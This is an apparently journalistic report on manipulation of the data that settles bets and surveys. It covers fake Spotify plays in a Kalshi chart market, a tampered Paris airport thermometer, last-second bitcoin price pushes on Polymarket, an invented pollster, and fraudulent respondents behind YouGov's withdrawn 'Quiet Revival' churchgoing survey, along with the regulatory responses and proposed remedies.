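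| Source of income | Total | Per thousand fake plays |
|---|---|---|
| Royalties at half a cent per play | $2,615 | $5 |
| 70,000 winning contracts, minus an average price of 10 cents | $63,000 | $120 |
| 70,000 winning contracts, ignoring what they cost | $70,000 | $134 |

The $134 is an upper bound because other people probably held some of the contracts, and whoever bought them had to pay for them. At 2.5 cents each, 70,000 contracts would cost $1,750, but such a large order would push up the price, so the table also gives a total for an average price of 10 cents. The $3 million in news reports is the amount traded on all the artists in the market, which is far more than anyone could have won on Todd.

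Kalshi's rules might not have stopped one person from holding the whole position. The exchange's original terms for Spotify charts limited each trader to $25,000 on each outcome, but Kalshi later replaced such limits in many of its contracts with "accountability levels". An exchange can question a trader who exceeds an accountability level or order them to hold less, but exceeding the level doesn't automatically break a rule.

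The plays were probably cheap. About 820 accounts like Smith's could have produced them in a day. Subscriptions for those accounts would cost about $2,100 for a month at the family-plan price he paid, or $4 per thousand plays. A careful faker would use more accounts, since one that plays the same song 636 times in a day is easy to spot. Even at ten times the price, the plays would cost $21,000, a third of the $63,000 in the table.

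The scheme could also be profitable even if it usually failed. With $2,100 spent on plays and $7,000 on contracts, the faker would make money on average if the plays stayed in Spotify's count until settlement in just one of every seven attempts. They had to stay there for only about a day. Spotify removed them two days after the surge, in time to withhold the royalties but too late to affect the bet.

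### Who might have bought them

Spotify has confirmed that the plays were artificial, but the claim that a bettor paid for them is an allegation. Complete Music Update reports that Spotify has offered no opinion on who was responsible. Gil found no definitive evidence against Kalshi traders. None of the coverage suggests that Todd or his label was involved.

The best evidence against a bettor is the rise in open interest before the surge, though it has innocent explanations. Every contract has someone on each side, so the $70,000 includes bets by people like Davies, whose $4,500 would have bought about 4,600 contracts against Todd at 97.5 cents each. Some who bet on Todd may simply have thought 2.5 cents was a good price for a song that had been near the top for weeks. Kalshi can see who they were and when they bought. DeNault wrote that the exchange wasn't seeing "any evidence of a trader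 or traders suspiciously benefiting", but Kalshi doesn't publish its traders' positions, so outsiders can't check.

The Polymarket account Davies suspected had bet on Dean and Drake, neither of whom reached first place in the last days of June. The evidence he found there doesn't link the account to "Earrings". The account's owner may also have held contracts on Todd at Kalshi, but nobody has produced evidence of this.

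Davies is an interested party. He would have lost $13,000 if Dean had won and $17,000 if Drake had, and he wants Kalshi to repay the traders who lost money on Todd. His claims about the plays are well supported, since Garbage Day found the same American surge and Spotify confirmed the fake plays. The open-interest figures are harder to verify. He published his emails with DeNault with his article.

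No one has shown that AI agents were involved, and ordinary bots could have produced the fake plays. An AI agent could search hundreds of contracts for a song that is close to first place and cheap to bet on, but so could a person with a spreadsheet. Cheaper labor would also have added little to the profit, since making the fake plays free with AI would have saved perhaps $2,100 on a scheme worth up to $63,000.

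### Whether Kalshi should have waited

Kalshi had a good argument for paying. Its *CFTC Regulation 40.2(a) Notification Regarding the Initial Listing* (2024), filed with the regulator, sets the terms for bets on a Spotify chart for a particular day. The result is whatever the chart shows at 10 a.m. Eastern time after publication, and later revisions don't count. *RANKLIST*, Kalshi's more general terms for bets on rankings, also excludes them. The chart had "Earrings" in first place, and it still does. Some of the people who bet on Todd were presumably honest, and if the plays had turned out to be real, it would have been unfair to refuse to pay them because a trader on the losing side had complained.

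But the 2024 terms also let Kalshi, at its sole discretion, postpone settlement to review an outcome. Kalshi didn't always pay quickly, either. Davies says it took three days to pay out on Olivia Rodrigo's number one in mid-June, and more than a week on Michael Jackson's. He says it paid on Rodrigo's only after he reminded it. DeNault wrote that only Spotify could tell whether the plays were real. If so, Kalshi had a reason to wait for Spotify's answer, which would have come the next day.

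It is less clear what Kalshi should have done with that answer. Since Spotify did not change the daily chart, a strict reading of the terms would still have made Todd a winner. Kalshi has some freedom in unclear cases. In February 2026, bettors disagreed about whether Cardi B had "performed" in the Super Bowl halftime show, where she danced but may not have sung. Fortune (2026) reports that Kalshi settled that market at the last price before it paused trading, 26 cents for yes and 74 cents for no. For "Earrings", settling at the last price would have helped only if Kalshi had used a price from before the chart came out, because afterward a contract on Todd was almost certain to win.

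Kalshi could also have returned everyone's stakes, or left the payouts alone and compensated the losers itself. It has corrected payouts before, crediting traders in a dispute over American football bets after deciding that it had settled a market "in error", according to nexteventhorizon's *Why Wasn't Kalshi Paying Traders That Won NFL Futures Bets?* But that mistake was Kalshi's own, whereas in June it had read the chart correctly. Davies's case for a delay is therefore stronger than his case for a refund.

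### What changed afterward

Spotify defended its "best in class detection" and said it doesn't pay royalties on manipulated plays. Music Business Worldwide reports that a source at Spotify told The Hollywood Reporter the company would add checks before publishing its charts. This could help more than faster removal afterward, because a bet on a chart can settle soon after publication. Asking the exchanges to remove its logo shows that Spotify isn't their partner, but they can still settle bets on a public chart.

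Kalshi had announced new safeguards on June 9, three weeks before the surge, including risk scores for markets especially open to manipulation or insider trading, according to PYMNTS's *Kalshi Probes Trading Spike After Spotify Detects Song Chart Manipulation*. By July 26, Davies reported, Kalshi had stopped listing new Spotify markets, though people could still trade in the one for July. The Fader's *Kalshi users are botting streams now* (2026) had called it likely that the exchange would reimburse the losers, but Davies had received no money or reply. As of early December 2026, there were no public reports of a refund, a criminal charge or a finding about who bought the plays.

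Ashley Ebersole, a former Securities and Exchange Commission lawyer, argued in Benzinga's *Spotify Deleted 500,000 Fake Malcolm Todd Streams* that faking plays to influence a regulated contract probably violates the federal ban on false reports that affect commodity prices. Ebersole thought Kalshi had done nothing wrong (Benzinga has a data agreement with Kalshi).

Ebersole was less sure about paying real people to play a song on their own accounts, which he called "a gray area" because the listening would be real. On paper, paying 52,300 people a dollar each to play "Earrings" ten times would have cost less than the $63,000 a single holder of the bet on Todd might have made, though it would have been hard to keep secret.

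## Weather readings, bitcoin prices and invented polls used to win bets

Whoever pushed "Earrings" up the chart needed half a million fake plays. A single thermometer reading can settle a bet on the weather, so someone can cheat without bot accounts or AI agents.

### A thermometer at Charles de Gaulle airport

In April 2026, Polymarket settled bets on the daily high temperature in Paris using readings from a sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport. The sensor recorded suspicious spikes on April 6 and April 15. On April 15, an anonymous trader called xX25Xx bet $119 that the temperature would pass 64°F (about 18°C) and made a $21,398 profit, according to Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026).

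A $119 bet that returns about $21,500 means the contracts cost roughly half a cent each, implying odds of about 1 in 180. As with the bet on "Earrings", cheating could therefore pay even if it usually failed. If each attempt required $100 of equipment, roughly one success in a hundred would cover the stakes and equipment, leaving aside the risk of arrest.

There is good evidence that something heated the sensor. Bubblemaps, a French analytics firm, found that no other weather station in the area recorded the spike, and warm air would have reached several of them. Local meteorologists ruled out a natural cause. Météo-France, the national weather service, filed a complaint with the airport police about possible tampering.

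The evidence against the trader is circumstantial. The winning bet was 20 times the trader's usual bet of about $6, and the trader deleted the account after the meteorologists spoke up. Someone who often makes small bets on unlikely weather will sometimes win, but it would be a strange coincidence for the largest bet to fall on the day of a spike that no other station recorded.

The hair dryer that made the story famous is a guess by Polymarket users and weather enthusiasts, who suggested, partly as a joke, a battery-powered hair dryer or a lighter. Neither the police nor a court had confirmed either one, and in late April the authorities were still investigating.

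Polymarket now settles its Paris bets with a sensor at another airport, Le Bourget. That may help if the new sensor is harder to reach, but the bets still depend on one device. Using the middle reading of three stations would be safer, because a cheat would have to heat two thermometers in different places on the same afternoon. If two stations show 15°C and someone heats the third to 19°C, the middle reading is still 15°C, while the average rises to 16.3°C.

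### Pushing the price of bitcoin for ten seconds

A price that combines many sources can still be easy to move if the sources follow one another. Polymarket's five-minute bitcoin contracts, launched on February 12, 2026, pay $1 if bitcoin ends a five-minute window at or above its starting price. Until August they settled on a single price at the close, supplied by Chainlink, a service that combines prices from many exchanges by repeatedly taking the middle value. But unlike thermometers at different airports, exchanges affect one another's readings. Traders who profit from price gaps between exchanges close those gaps within seconds, so moving the price on one large exchange also moves it on the rest.

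In *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), from Stanford and Singapore Management University, looked for such pushes on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. They matched Binance's trading records to over 60 million Polymarket trades. They compared three periods between July 2025 and April 2026: before Polymarket had any of these short contracts, when it had only the fifteen-minute and four-hour versions, and after it added the five-minute version.

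After the launch, net buying or selling on Binance in the last ten seconds of each window rose by about 50%. The increase was 3.9 times as large in the 6% of windows where the bet was still close to even, which is when moving the price is most likely to change the result. In those windows, about a quarter of the price movement reversed within ten seconds. A price movement caused by real news would have been more likely to last.

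The researchers then picked out the tenth of windows, about 1,600, where trading at the end was most lopsided relative to the rest of the window. In some of them, the late trading went against a side that Polymarket traders had given at least a 90% chance just before the close. Those favorites lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal windows.

The timing and the reversal are better evidence of intent than that figure, because any burst of buying or selling large enough to qualify would make some favorites lose, whatever the reason for it. The comparison with the fifteen-minute contract is also better evidence. That contract settled by the same rule, but trading rose by only 7% at its closes, with no detectable effect on the price.

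Hedging could be an innocent explanation for the pushes. A professional who has sold many "up" contracts may buy bitcoin to offset the risk, and when a bet is nearly even, the amount needed can change sharply in the last seconds. Dai and colleagues reply that hedgers would build their positions gradually, and that a nearly decided bet leaves almost nothing to hedge. The second point is stronger because the pushes also appeared in windows that were nearly decided.

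The researchers estimate that 821 of the roughly 243,000 accounts that traded the contract made $8.2 million in the suspect windows over two months, or about $5,000 per window and $10,000 per account. In those windows, ordinary traders lost $7.6 million and professional market makers, who offer to buy and sell all day, lost $0.6 million.

These sums are less certain than the trading pattern because the researchers identified the manipulators by their profits. The 821 accounts broke even in the other windows, which fits manipulation but also fits luck. Accounts picked for their large profits in some windows would tend to look ordinary in the rest even if they had only been lucky. With hundreds of thousands of accounts to choose from, luck could explain part of the $8.2 million.

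Ordinary traders can lose even in windows that nobody manipulates. In the researchers' model, bitcoin dealers see that someone has bought an "up" contract and suspect that the buyer may push up bitcoin's price later, so they treat late bitcoin purchases as weaker evidence of good news and raise their prices less. This makes the closing price slightly less likely to favor anyone who bought "up". A manipulator can offset this by pushing up bitcoin's price, but an honest buyer has paid the same amount for a contract that wins less often.

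This kind of manipulation takes money and speed. An ordinary trading program can place an order ten seconds before a deadline, and nothing in the study suggests that the traders used AI agents. The sums were manageable, even though bitcoin is a huge market. In the median window, people traded about 105,000 contracts on Polymarket and $3.15 million of bitcoin on Binance, and a manipulator had to outweigh only the last few seconds of trading.

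### Why an average costs more to move

One of the two remedies Dai and colleagues propose is a longer contract, which gives the price more time to move away from its starting point before the close. In their model, orders arrive one at a time, and pushing the price can decide the bet only if buys and sells are almost balanced at the end. If one order in five comes from someone who knows where the price is heading and the rest are random, the chance of an exact balance is 48% after two orders, 20% after ten and 3% after sixty.

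The other remedy is to settle on an average price. Suppose a trader will collect an extra $1,000 if bitcoin rises by 0.05%. Buying $1 million of bitcoin lifts the price by that much for ten seconds, after which it falls back and the trader sells. The trader pays an average of 0.025% above the starting price, and so loses $250 on the bitcoin, ignoring fees.

If the bet settles on a 60-second average, lifting the price by 0.05% for the last ten seconds raises the average by a sixth of that. To raise the average by the full 0.05%, the trader can repeat the push every ten seconds, six times in all, or make one push six times as high at the end. The high push is much more expensive because the trader buys six times as much bitcoin and overpays six times as much per bitcoin, losing 36 times as much as on one small push.

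| Settlement rule and method | Bitcoin bought | Loss on the bitcoin | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing price, one push | $1 million | $250 | $750 profit |
| 60-second average, six pushes | $6 million | $1,500 | $500 loss |
| 60-second average, one high push | $6 million | $9,000 | $8,000 loss |

A trader with $10,000 at stake would still make $8,500 from six pushes, so averaging works best with a limit on how much one person can win. Other traders would also have a full minute to notice the odd price and sell into it, which would raise the cost of the six pushes further.

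Polymarket began settling the five-minute contract on a 30-second average on August 7, after the first version of the study appeared on June 30 and Bloomberg reported on it in July. It lengthened the average to 60 seconds on August 14. Dai and colleagues found that the last-second pushes largely disappeared, and that those that remained no longer changed results more often than in normal windows. Manipulators didn't seem to start spreading their trades over the minute instead.

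The researchers also report that 921 accounts, chosen by the same method as the 821, made $7.4 million in suspect windows in the 79 days before the change and only $8,000 in the 79 days after it. Accounts that had won by luck would also have stopped winning, so the fall in profits is weaker evidence than the change in trading on Binance. That change in trading doesn't rule out hedging, since an average also reduces the need for last-second hedges. Under either explanation, the closing seconds decided fewer bets than before.

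Other exchanges already avoid settling bets on a single closing price. CME Group, a large American futures exchange, settles its hourly event contracts on the average price over the last 30 or 60 seconds. Nasdaq's yes-or-no options on its index of 100 large companies use prices from the closing auction, which pools orders from many participants.

The Paris bets settled on the day's maximum temperature, so a cheat needed only one brief spike and could choose when to cause it. If a heat source raised a reading by 4°C for three minutes, the day's maximum could rise by up to 4°C, but the average for that hour would rise by only 0.2°C. Bettors might find the warmest hour's average less natural than the day's high, but someone would have to stand next to the sensor for an hour to raise that average by 4°C.

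### Polls from a company that didn't exist

In August 2026, a fake company called Median Strategies published invented polls on the Los Angeles mayor's race and on elections in Wisconsin and Nevada. Michigan Public's *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets* recounts that the Los Angeles Times exposed the hoax and The Guardian identified its author as 21-year-old Rahil Prakash.

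By then, several news organizations had reported the figures as real. Mayor Karen Bass had shared the Los Angeles poll, which showed her in a good position for the November election, on social media. After the poll was exposed as fake, her campaign called for criminal prosecution of "bad faith attempts to influence elections".

Prakash called the polls "a short-term social experiment" to see how fast made-up figures would spread, and said no one had placed bets on the races. Two people who knew about Prakash's trades on Kalshi told Michigan Public that none were on races covered by the polls. A Polymarket employee said Prakash didn't appear to have an account there. But Polymarket's overseas exchange lets people trade anonymously with cryptocurrency, so the company can't rule out an account under another name or one belonging to a friend.

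Unlike heating a thermometer, publishing a fake poll doesn't change the result that settles an election contract, unless the poll changes how people vote. The faker would make money by buying contracts at a low price, publishing the poll and selling to people who believed it. If 10,000 contracts rose from 40 to 43 cents, the profit would be $300. If a contract settled on the poll itself or on an average of polls, the faker could hold it to the end and collect the full dollar.

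Kalshi saw the hoax as good news for election betting. Its spokesman, Jack Such, said the markets "barely reacted at all" while campaigns and newsrooms fell for the poll. He said this was because traders lose money when they act on bad information. Kalshi also cited its own study of the Los Angeles mayoral primary, in which a trader spent more than a million dollars betting on Spencer Pratt, a Republican, and moved the odds for only nine seconds.

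The Pratt example shows that traders will sell to someone who overpays, but it doesn't show that they can recognize a false poll. Eddie Vale, a Democratic strategist, argued that prices mostly follow polls and news stories after a delay. Vale had worked for David Crowley, who won Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor after both the polls and Kalshi's traders gave him little chance. If traders rely on polls that much, a more careful fake poll in a race with few real ones might do better than Prakash's did.

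Inventing a few percentages doesn't require AI, and Michigan Public doesn't mention any. A language model could make a fake pollster more convincing by producing a website, a description of its methods and tables of results by age and region. This material could delay the exposure of a hoax like Median Strategies, which reporters found was not a real company. AI agents that answer opinion polls are a different problem because they corrupt the results of real pollsters.

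### The American rules

An exchange registered with the CFTC may list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". This requirement predates the boom in event contracts, and in a 2026 advisory the CFTC reminded exchanges of it and of their duty to monitor trading in real time, according to the law firm Katten's *Game Plan or Game Changer*. In its March guidance, the agency described exchanges as the front-line regulators for this standard, according to The Block's *CFTC unveils sweeping rule proposal for fast-growing prediction markets*. Exchanges are therefore the first to judge whether a contract is too easy to rig, even though they earn money when people trade it.

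"Readily" is also vague. An exchange could make it more precise by comparing the estimated cost of moving the number with the most one trader could win. The Paris bet would clearly have failed this test, since a few minutes of heat may have been worth over $21,000. But the trader used Polymarket's overseas exchange, which the CFTC doesn't regulate and which Americans can reach only by disguising their location.

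The CFTC's main new proposal addresses a separate question, whether some subjects are unfit for betting at all. Congress named five: terrorism, assassination, war, gaming and illegal activity. The CFTC's existing regulation bans contracts on all of them. In June 2026 the agency proposed judging each contract individually, according to Cahill's *CFTC Event Contract Proposal Outlines the Way Ahead for Prediction Markets* (2026). It would treat bets on a final score or a season's statistics more favorably than bets that depend on pure chance or on the actions of one person, who is easier to bribe than a team.

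The CFTC's proposed rule, *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), lists three general considerations: whether the contract's price gives the public useful information, whether the contract threatens the integrity of the market, and whether the exchange can police it. *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (Gayed, 2026) reports that the agency took comments until July 27 and approved the final rule on December 4. The rule takes effect 60 days after official publication, so in February 2027 at the earliest.

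The rule will probably do little about manipulation like that seen in Paris or on Binance. Under its narrow definition, a contract "involves" one of the five subjects only if an event in that activity determines the payout. A temperature, a bitcoin price or a music chart doesn't normally fall under any of them, so the new review of market integrity would not apply unless the CFTC added similar subjects to the list. These contracts still rely on the older manipulation standard for protection. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *CFTC Issues Prediction Market Notice of Proposed Rulemaking on Public Interest Determinations* (2026) points out that exchanges must meet that standard as well as the new rule.

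Once someone has cheated, the CFTC's main tool is Rule 180.1, which bans fraud and deception in connection with these trades. *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct* (Levin, Deegan and colleagues, 2026) explains that trading on secret information is generally illegal only if the trader obtained or used the information deceptively, in breach of a duty to its source.

Most of the traders that exchanges have caught in 2026 had an obvious connection to the event they bet on. Michigan Public lists a special forces soldier who bet on the operation to capture Venezuela's president, the operator of President Trump's teleprompter, and George Santos, a former congressman who bet against his own attendance at the State of the Union address. In such cases, an investigator can start with a short list of people who knew or controlled the outcome. Suspects are harder to narrow down when the bet is on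 a bitcoin price or a temperature reading, because almost anyone with enough money can move the price and anyone who can get near the thermometer can heat it.

Trading records could narrow that search. On November 23, the CFTC approved a rule on traders' identities that also brings the reporting of event contracts closer to that of futures, but it won't identify anonymous traders on an overseas exchange. On December 3, the agency also proposed limits on advertising, including "risk-free" bonuses and undisclosed payments to influencers, Gayed reports. Such limits could reduce the number of inexperienced traders on the losing side, and therefore how much a manipulator can win.

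### Whether traders correct manipulation themselves

Defenders of prediction markets argue on economic grounds that manipulation is mostly harmless. If someone pushes a contract from 40 to 60 cents without good reason, better-informed traders can profit by selling at 60. That opportunity attracts more of them, and the price may end up more accurate than before. Dai and colleagues cite theory and historical cases that support this, and Kalshi's nine seconds are a recent example.

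The argument assumes that the manipulator can't change the outcome. A trader who sold "yes" on the warm day in Paris at half a cent was probably right about the weather but still lost. When someone can alter the number at settlement, informed traders lose their money to the manipulator instead of correcting the error, and having more of them on the other side makes the scheme more profitable.

Michael Selig, the CFTC's chairman, defends the new rule as "a durable, transparent framework". The agency argues that event contracts give the public useful forecasts and let people insure themselves against events such as bad weather. Insurance is a good reason not to ban temperature contracts altogether, but a business that uses them to cover losses on hot days needs accurate temperature readings even more than a gambler does.

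State officials object that the exchanges offer gambling under another name. The Washington Examiner's *Trump administration unveils new prediction market regulations* names Utah Governor Spencer Cox, whose state bans gambling, as one of the most vocal opponents. Critics can also point to a conflict of interest involving the president's son. Donald Trump Jr. advises Kalshi and has invested in Polymarket through a venture capital firm, The Block reports, while the president backs the CFTC's claim to sole authority over both exchanges.

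Amanda Fischer of Better Markets, a group that campaigns for financial reform, argues that the exchanges catch manipulators only after the fact and that this isn't good enough for elections. She wants regulators to ban election contracts as contrary to the public interest. An exchange can refund traders who lost money on a false number, but it can't undo any effect the number had on how people voted.

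## A British survey on churchgoing withdrawn over fraudulent respondents

Rahil Prakash's polls were easy to debunk once reporters looked for the company behind them. In 2024 YouGov, one of Britain's best-known pollsters, ran a real survey on churchgoing that also produced wrong results, because some respondents were fraudulent. The Bible Society, the charity that commissioned the survey, published the results as *The Quiet Revival* in April 2025 and withdrew them on March 26, 2026.

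The report compared two online surveys of adults in England and Wales, one of 19,101 people in 2018 and one of 13,146 in 2024. Lamb reported for CNN that the share who said they went to church at least monthly rose from 8% to 12%. Baptist Times' *The quiet revival* put the increase at 2 million churchgoers. Among people aged 18 to 24, the share rose from 4% to 16%. In Premier Christianity, Fowle quotes the Society's claim of a "period of rapid growth, driven by young adults and in particular young men".

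### What random samples showed

Both surveys used an *opt-in panel*, a pool of people who have signed up to answer online surveys, usually for small rewards. YouGov pays its panel in points, and 5,000 points buy a £50 gift card, according to Baptist News Global. The company picks a sample that matches the population on age, region and other traits, then gives some answers more weight to correct any remaining imbalance. This can work well, but only if the members are who they say they are.

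For a *probability sample*, researchers choose people at random from a list that covers the population. The research institute NatCen draws the sample for its British Social Attitudes survey from a list of postal addresses. Many people ignore the invitation, so these surveys need weighting too. But nobody can volunteer, and someone would need to control 50 of the chosen addresses to answer 50 times.

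In January 2026, Pew Research Center's *Has there been a Christian revival among young adults in the U.K.?* compared the two kinds of survey. The random sample, which also covers Scotland, gave the opposite result.

| At least monthly churchgoing | 2018 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, all adults | 8% | 12% |
| YouGov, ages 18–24 | 4% | 16% |
| British Social Attitudes, all adults | 12% | 9% |
| British Social Attitudes, ages 18–34 | 8% | 6% |

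The last row is based on only 648 young adults in 2018 and 736 in 2024. Chance alone could produce a difference of nearly three points, so the fall from 8% to 6% doesn't prove that young people go to church less. But the fall is very hard to reconcile with the Society's survey, in which the share of churchgoing Christians aged 18 to 34 more than tripled.

The British Social Attitudes survey also changed its method. Interviewers visited people at home until 2020, and since then most respondents have answered online. People may find it easier to say online than in person that they never go to church, which could account for some of the fall since 2018. The change can't hide a recent revival, though, because the survey has used the same method since the pandemic. NatCen's *No revival in sight* reports that 12% of Christians attended weekly in 2021, when the pandemic was still keeping people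 away, and 13% in both 2024 and 2025.

### A year of objections

Critics identified the likely cause long before YouGov found it. In The Tablet's *Bible Society pulls flawed ‘Quiet Revival’ report* (2026), David Voas, an emeritus professor at University College London who studies religion, says experts had warned the Society about "bogus respondents, repeat respondents, people overseas interested in the rewards". Humanists UK's *Gen Z churchgoing is actually still declining* (2026) pointed out that the churches' own attendance records agreed with the random sample. Humanists UK campaigns against religious privilege, so it had an obvious interest in the result, but anyone could check those records.

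Few people heard the objections. The political scientist John Curtice published a paper in December 2025 concluding that the British Social Attitudes data did not support a revival. Pew found that the paper got no media coverage in its first three weeks, while The Guardian and Sky News were still citing *The Quiet Revival* uncritically in January.

The Society delayed publication for three months while its researchers asked YouGov about weighting, sampling error and changes in the panel. Its chief executive writes in *Bible Society withdraws its “Quiet Revival” report* (Williams, 2026) that YouGov repeatedly assured the Society over 15 months that the method and conclusions were sound. In the meantime, a spokesman defended the survey's "tried and trusted methodology", according to Christian Today's *YouGov to repeat ‘Quiet Revival’ study amid scrutiny*.

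YouGov agrees that its client, the Bible Society, had no access to the fraud-detection systems and couldn't have known they had failed. But the Society did have the survey answers, and Voas complains in Religion News Service's *UK's Bible Society on the defensive after retracting report on revival* (2026) that it refused for a year to let other researchers study them. Those researchers might have noticed repeated or contradictory answers, though they would have needed YouGov's account records to prove fraud.

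YouGov had rechecked the data when the report first attracted attention, and found nothing wrong. Its second review, with newer tools, found fraudulent respondents at a higher rate than in its other polls of the time, "enough to make a few points difference to the key result". YouGov's *Conclusions of investigation into 2024 Bible Society study* blames anti-fraud measures that staff had not administered "in the optimal way". The Society says that YouGov failed to activate important parts of the systems that screen out people abroad, people who answer more than once and people who answer at random. Neither has published the number of fraudulent respondents, and The Daily Declaration quotes the Society as saying that the number is now impossible to establish.

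The survey's design made the problem worse. YouGov set quotas for combinations of age and ethnicity to get a representative sample of young people from each ethnic group. Its panel has few genuine members in some of those groups, and fraudsters tend to pose as members of them because they expect to get more surveys, and so more rewards.

The people who cheated YouGov were after gift cards and presumably didn't care how many people go to church. The reported revival in churchgoing was a side effect of their fraud. By contrast, Michael Smith faked plays to collect royalties, and whoever bought the plays of "Earrings" probably wanted the song at number one.

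### Why rare behaviors suffer most

A *bogus respondent* is a survey taker who lies about their identity or answers without regard to the truth. The effect of such people on a yes-or-no question follows from a short formula:

observed share = (1 − b) × p + b × r

Here b is the share of respondents who are bogus, p is the true rate and r is the rate at which bogus respondents say yes. Suppose 4% of young adults really go to church every month, bogus respondents say yes half the time, and 26% of the sample is bogus. The honest respondents then contribute 3 percentage points and the bogus ones 13, so the survey reports 16%.

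The example uses the survey's figures for ages 18 to 24, but it doesn't estimate the actual fraud, because many combinations of b and r give the same result. If bogus respondents said yes 90% of the time, they would need to make up 14% of the sample. If they chose at random from eight answers, three of which meant monthly or more, they would need to make up 36%.

The formula can also be written as an error, b × (r − p), which grows as the true rate moves away from r. With 10% bogus respondents who say yes half the time, the results would be:

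| True share | Observed share |
|---|---|
| 1% | 5.9% |
| 4% | 8.6% |
| 20% | 23% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 86% |

In this example, the measured share falls by four points for something that 90% of people do, which few readers would notice, but more than doubles for something that 4% do. Random answers also hardly change the result of a close two-way election poll, which is one reason not to dismiss every opt-in poll. In *A viral poll result got debunked. People are learning the wrong lesson*, Sides (2024) makes this point about an earlier scandal.

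To create a rise, bogus respondents also have to become more common or say yes more often. If they had made up the same share of both surveys and answered the same way, they would have inflated both figures without widening the gap between them. Williams says there are no concerns about the 2018 survey, and YouGov says attacks on online surveys have increased in the past several years. A fairly clean first survey followed by a contaminated second one would look just like a revival.

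Estimates for small groups are especially easy to distort. Suppose 200 fraudsters get into a survey of 13,000 people and all claim to belong to the same group of 800. They make up 1.5% of the whole sample but a quarter of the group. At r = 50%, they would add less than one point to the survey's overall churchgoing rate but over 11 points to the group's.

Fake young respondents can't explain the whole rise. Only about a tenth of adults are aged 18 to 24, so a 12-point rise among them adds little more than one point to the total, which rose by four. Humanists UK notes that churchgoing rose in every age group in the survey. Either some fake respondents claimed to be older, or something else went wrong, such as a change in the kind of people who join the panel.

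### Pew's test questions

Pew, an American research institute, has tested opt-in respondents with questions whose true answer is known. In one study, 12% of the young respondents said they had a license to pilot a nuclear submarine, compared with 1% of those aged 65 and over. Practically no one has such a license, so at least 12% of the young group gave a false answer. If bogus respondents said yes half the time, they made up 24% of the group.

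Pew also found that young opt-in respondents are much more likely than others to answer yes to yes-or-no questions, whatever the truth. That would put r above one half and lower the estimate of b. Some of the supposed submariners may also have been real young people who were bored or joking, and others may not have been young.

A third test followed a December 2023 YouGov poll for The Economist that seemed to show widespread Holocaust denial among Americans under 30. The finding spread quickly because people were already arguing about campus protests over Israel. Pew asked the same question of its own panel, which it recruits at random by mail, and didn't get the same result. Pew has a stake in showing that random recruitment is better, but the submarine question doesn't depend on a comparison with its panel.

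### Whether there was a revival anyway

The Society published a new report alongside the withdrawal, arguing that the main message of the old one was still true. Sales of Bibles in Britain have risen by 106% in six years, and registrations for Alpha, an introductory course on Christianity, have risen by 35% in one year. In the Church of England, baptisms of teenagers and adults rose from 7,800 in 2024 to 8,700 in 2025. The Catholic diocese of Westminster expected to receive 800 adults at Easter 2026, the most in 15 years.

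None of these figures comes from an opt-in panel, and they may well reflect a real change among a small number of people. But 900 extra baptisms are far fewer than 2 million extra churchgoers. Infant baptisms are falling in both churches, and Voas thinks the main trend is "quiet quitting".

The new report also uses a random-sample survey by Pew, in which 50% of Christians aged 18 to 34 attended church at least monthly, compared with 34% of older Christians. In NatCen's data, young Christians are also more observant than those aged 55 and over, but the gap is smaller and isn't new. It averaged seven points before the pandemic and has been six since.

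There are also far fewer young Christians than older ones. In 2025, 25% of adults under 35 called themselves Christian, compared with 52% of those aged 55 and over. The younger Christians were more likely to go to church at least monthly (26%, compared with 20% of the older ones), but they made up only about 6.5% of all adults under 35, while older monthly churchgoers made up about 10.4% of their age group. NatCen suspects that where congregations look younger, it is mostly because they have lost older members. Among people aged 70 and over, weekly attendance fell from 18% in 2017 to 9% in 2025.

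It is harder to attribute to bogus respondents all of the rise YouGov found in belief in God among British adults aged 18 to 24, from 16% in mid-2021 to 45% in January 2025. To produce that rise on their own, bogus respondents would have to make up 85% of the sample if they said yes half the time, or 35% if they always said yes. Young people's beliefs may have changed somewhat, even though fewer of them now call themselves Christian. Pew reports that in the Labour Force Survey, a much larger random sample, the share of Christians among 18- to 34-year-olds fell from 37% in early 2018 to 28% in summer 2025.

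The withdrawn figures led churches and newspapers to debate a Christian comeback for a year, but there is little evidence that they influenced particular decisions. Robin Ham, a minister in Barrow, wrote in Psephizo's *What has happened to the Quiet Revival?* that churches seemed to have become more confident, and that "maybe we've got there the wrong way". In the same article Williams called attendance "actually a small part of the report". None of the coverage identifies a law, a grant or an appointment that depended on the numbers, so this case has no clear point at which they settled something, as there is with a bet or a royalty payment.

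YouGov promised to repeat the survey by early summer 2026 with its safeguards working, and the Society planned to add random-sample surveys from other companies. Williams expected to publish the results "probably in October", but news outlets had reported none by late November. If YouGov's figure for young adults drops back, fraud will be the likely explanation. The random samples will be more useful, because if the figure stays high, only a comparison with them can show whether the churchgoers are real. YouGov says that under 1% of its British panel now fails its fraud tests, but that figure doesn't include fake respondents who pass.

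### Faking surveys without AI

No public evidence connects AI with the YouGov sample. YouGov mentioned fraudulent respondents but not AI, and the Society lists failures that people could exploit by hand. After the withdrawal, Curtice warned that bots and AI are making opt-in surveys less accurate, but he was talking about polling in general. Chris Curtis, a market researcher who used to work for YouGov, describes the usual culprits as "fake or semi-automated accounts, controlled by one person". The political scientist Sean Westwood has shown that AI agents can answer such surveys without being detected, but someone who only wants the points can get them by clicking at random.

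In the United States, prosecutors have charged people inside the survey business with making up answers. Op4G, short for "Opinions for Good", was a market research company that split its payments between respondents and charities they chose. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Eight Defendants Indicted in International Conspiracy to Bill $10 Million*, from April 2025, alleges that three of its senior leaders decided in 2014 to raise revenue by fabricating data. Fabrication would avoid the often difficult work of finding enough people who fitted a client's requirements.

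Retraction Watch's *Decade-long fraud by market survey firm a ‘gut punch’ for researchers* (2026) describes how the firm faked survey responses. Employees, friends and relatives took surveys for money while posing as the kind of people the client wanted to survey. The company also recruited fake participants, whom it called "ants", in the United States, Serbia, India and Brazil. Staff mixed the ants' answers with genuine ones, a practice they called "scrambling the eggs". In 2018 several staff members moved the business to a second company, Slice.

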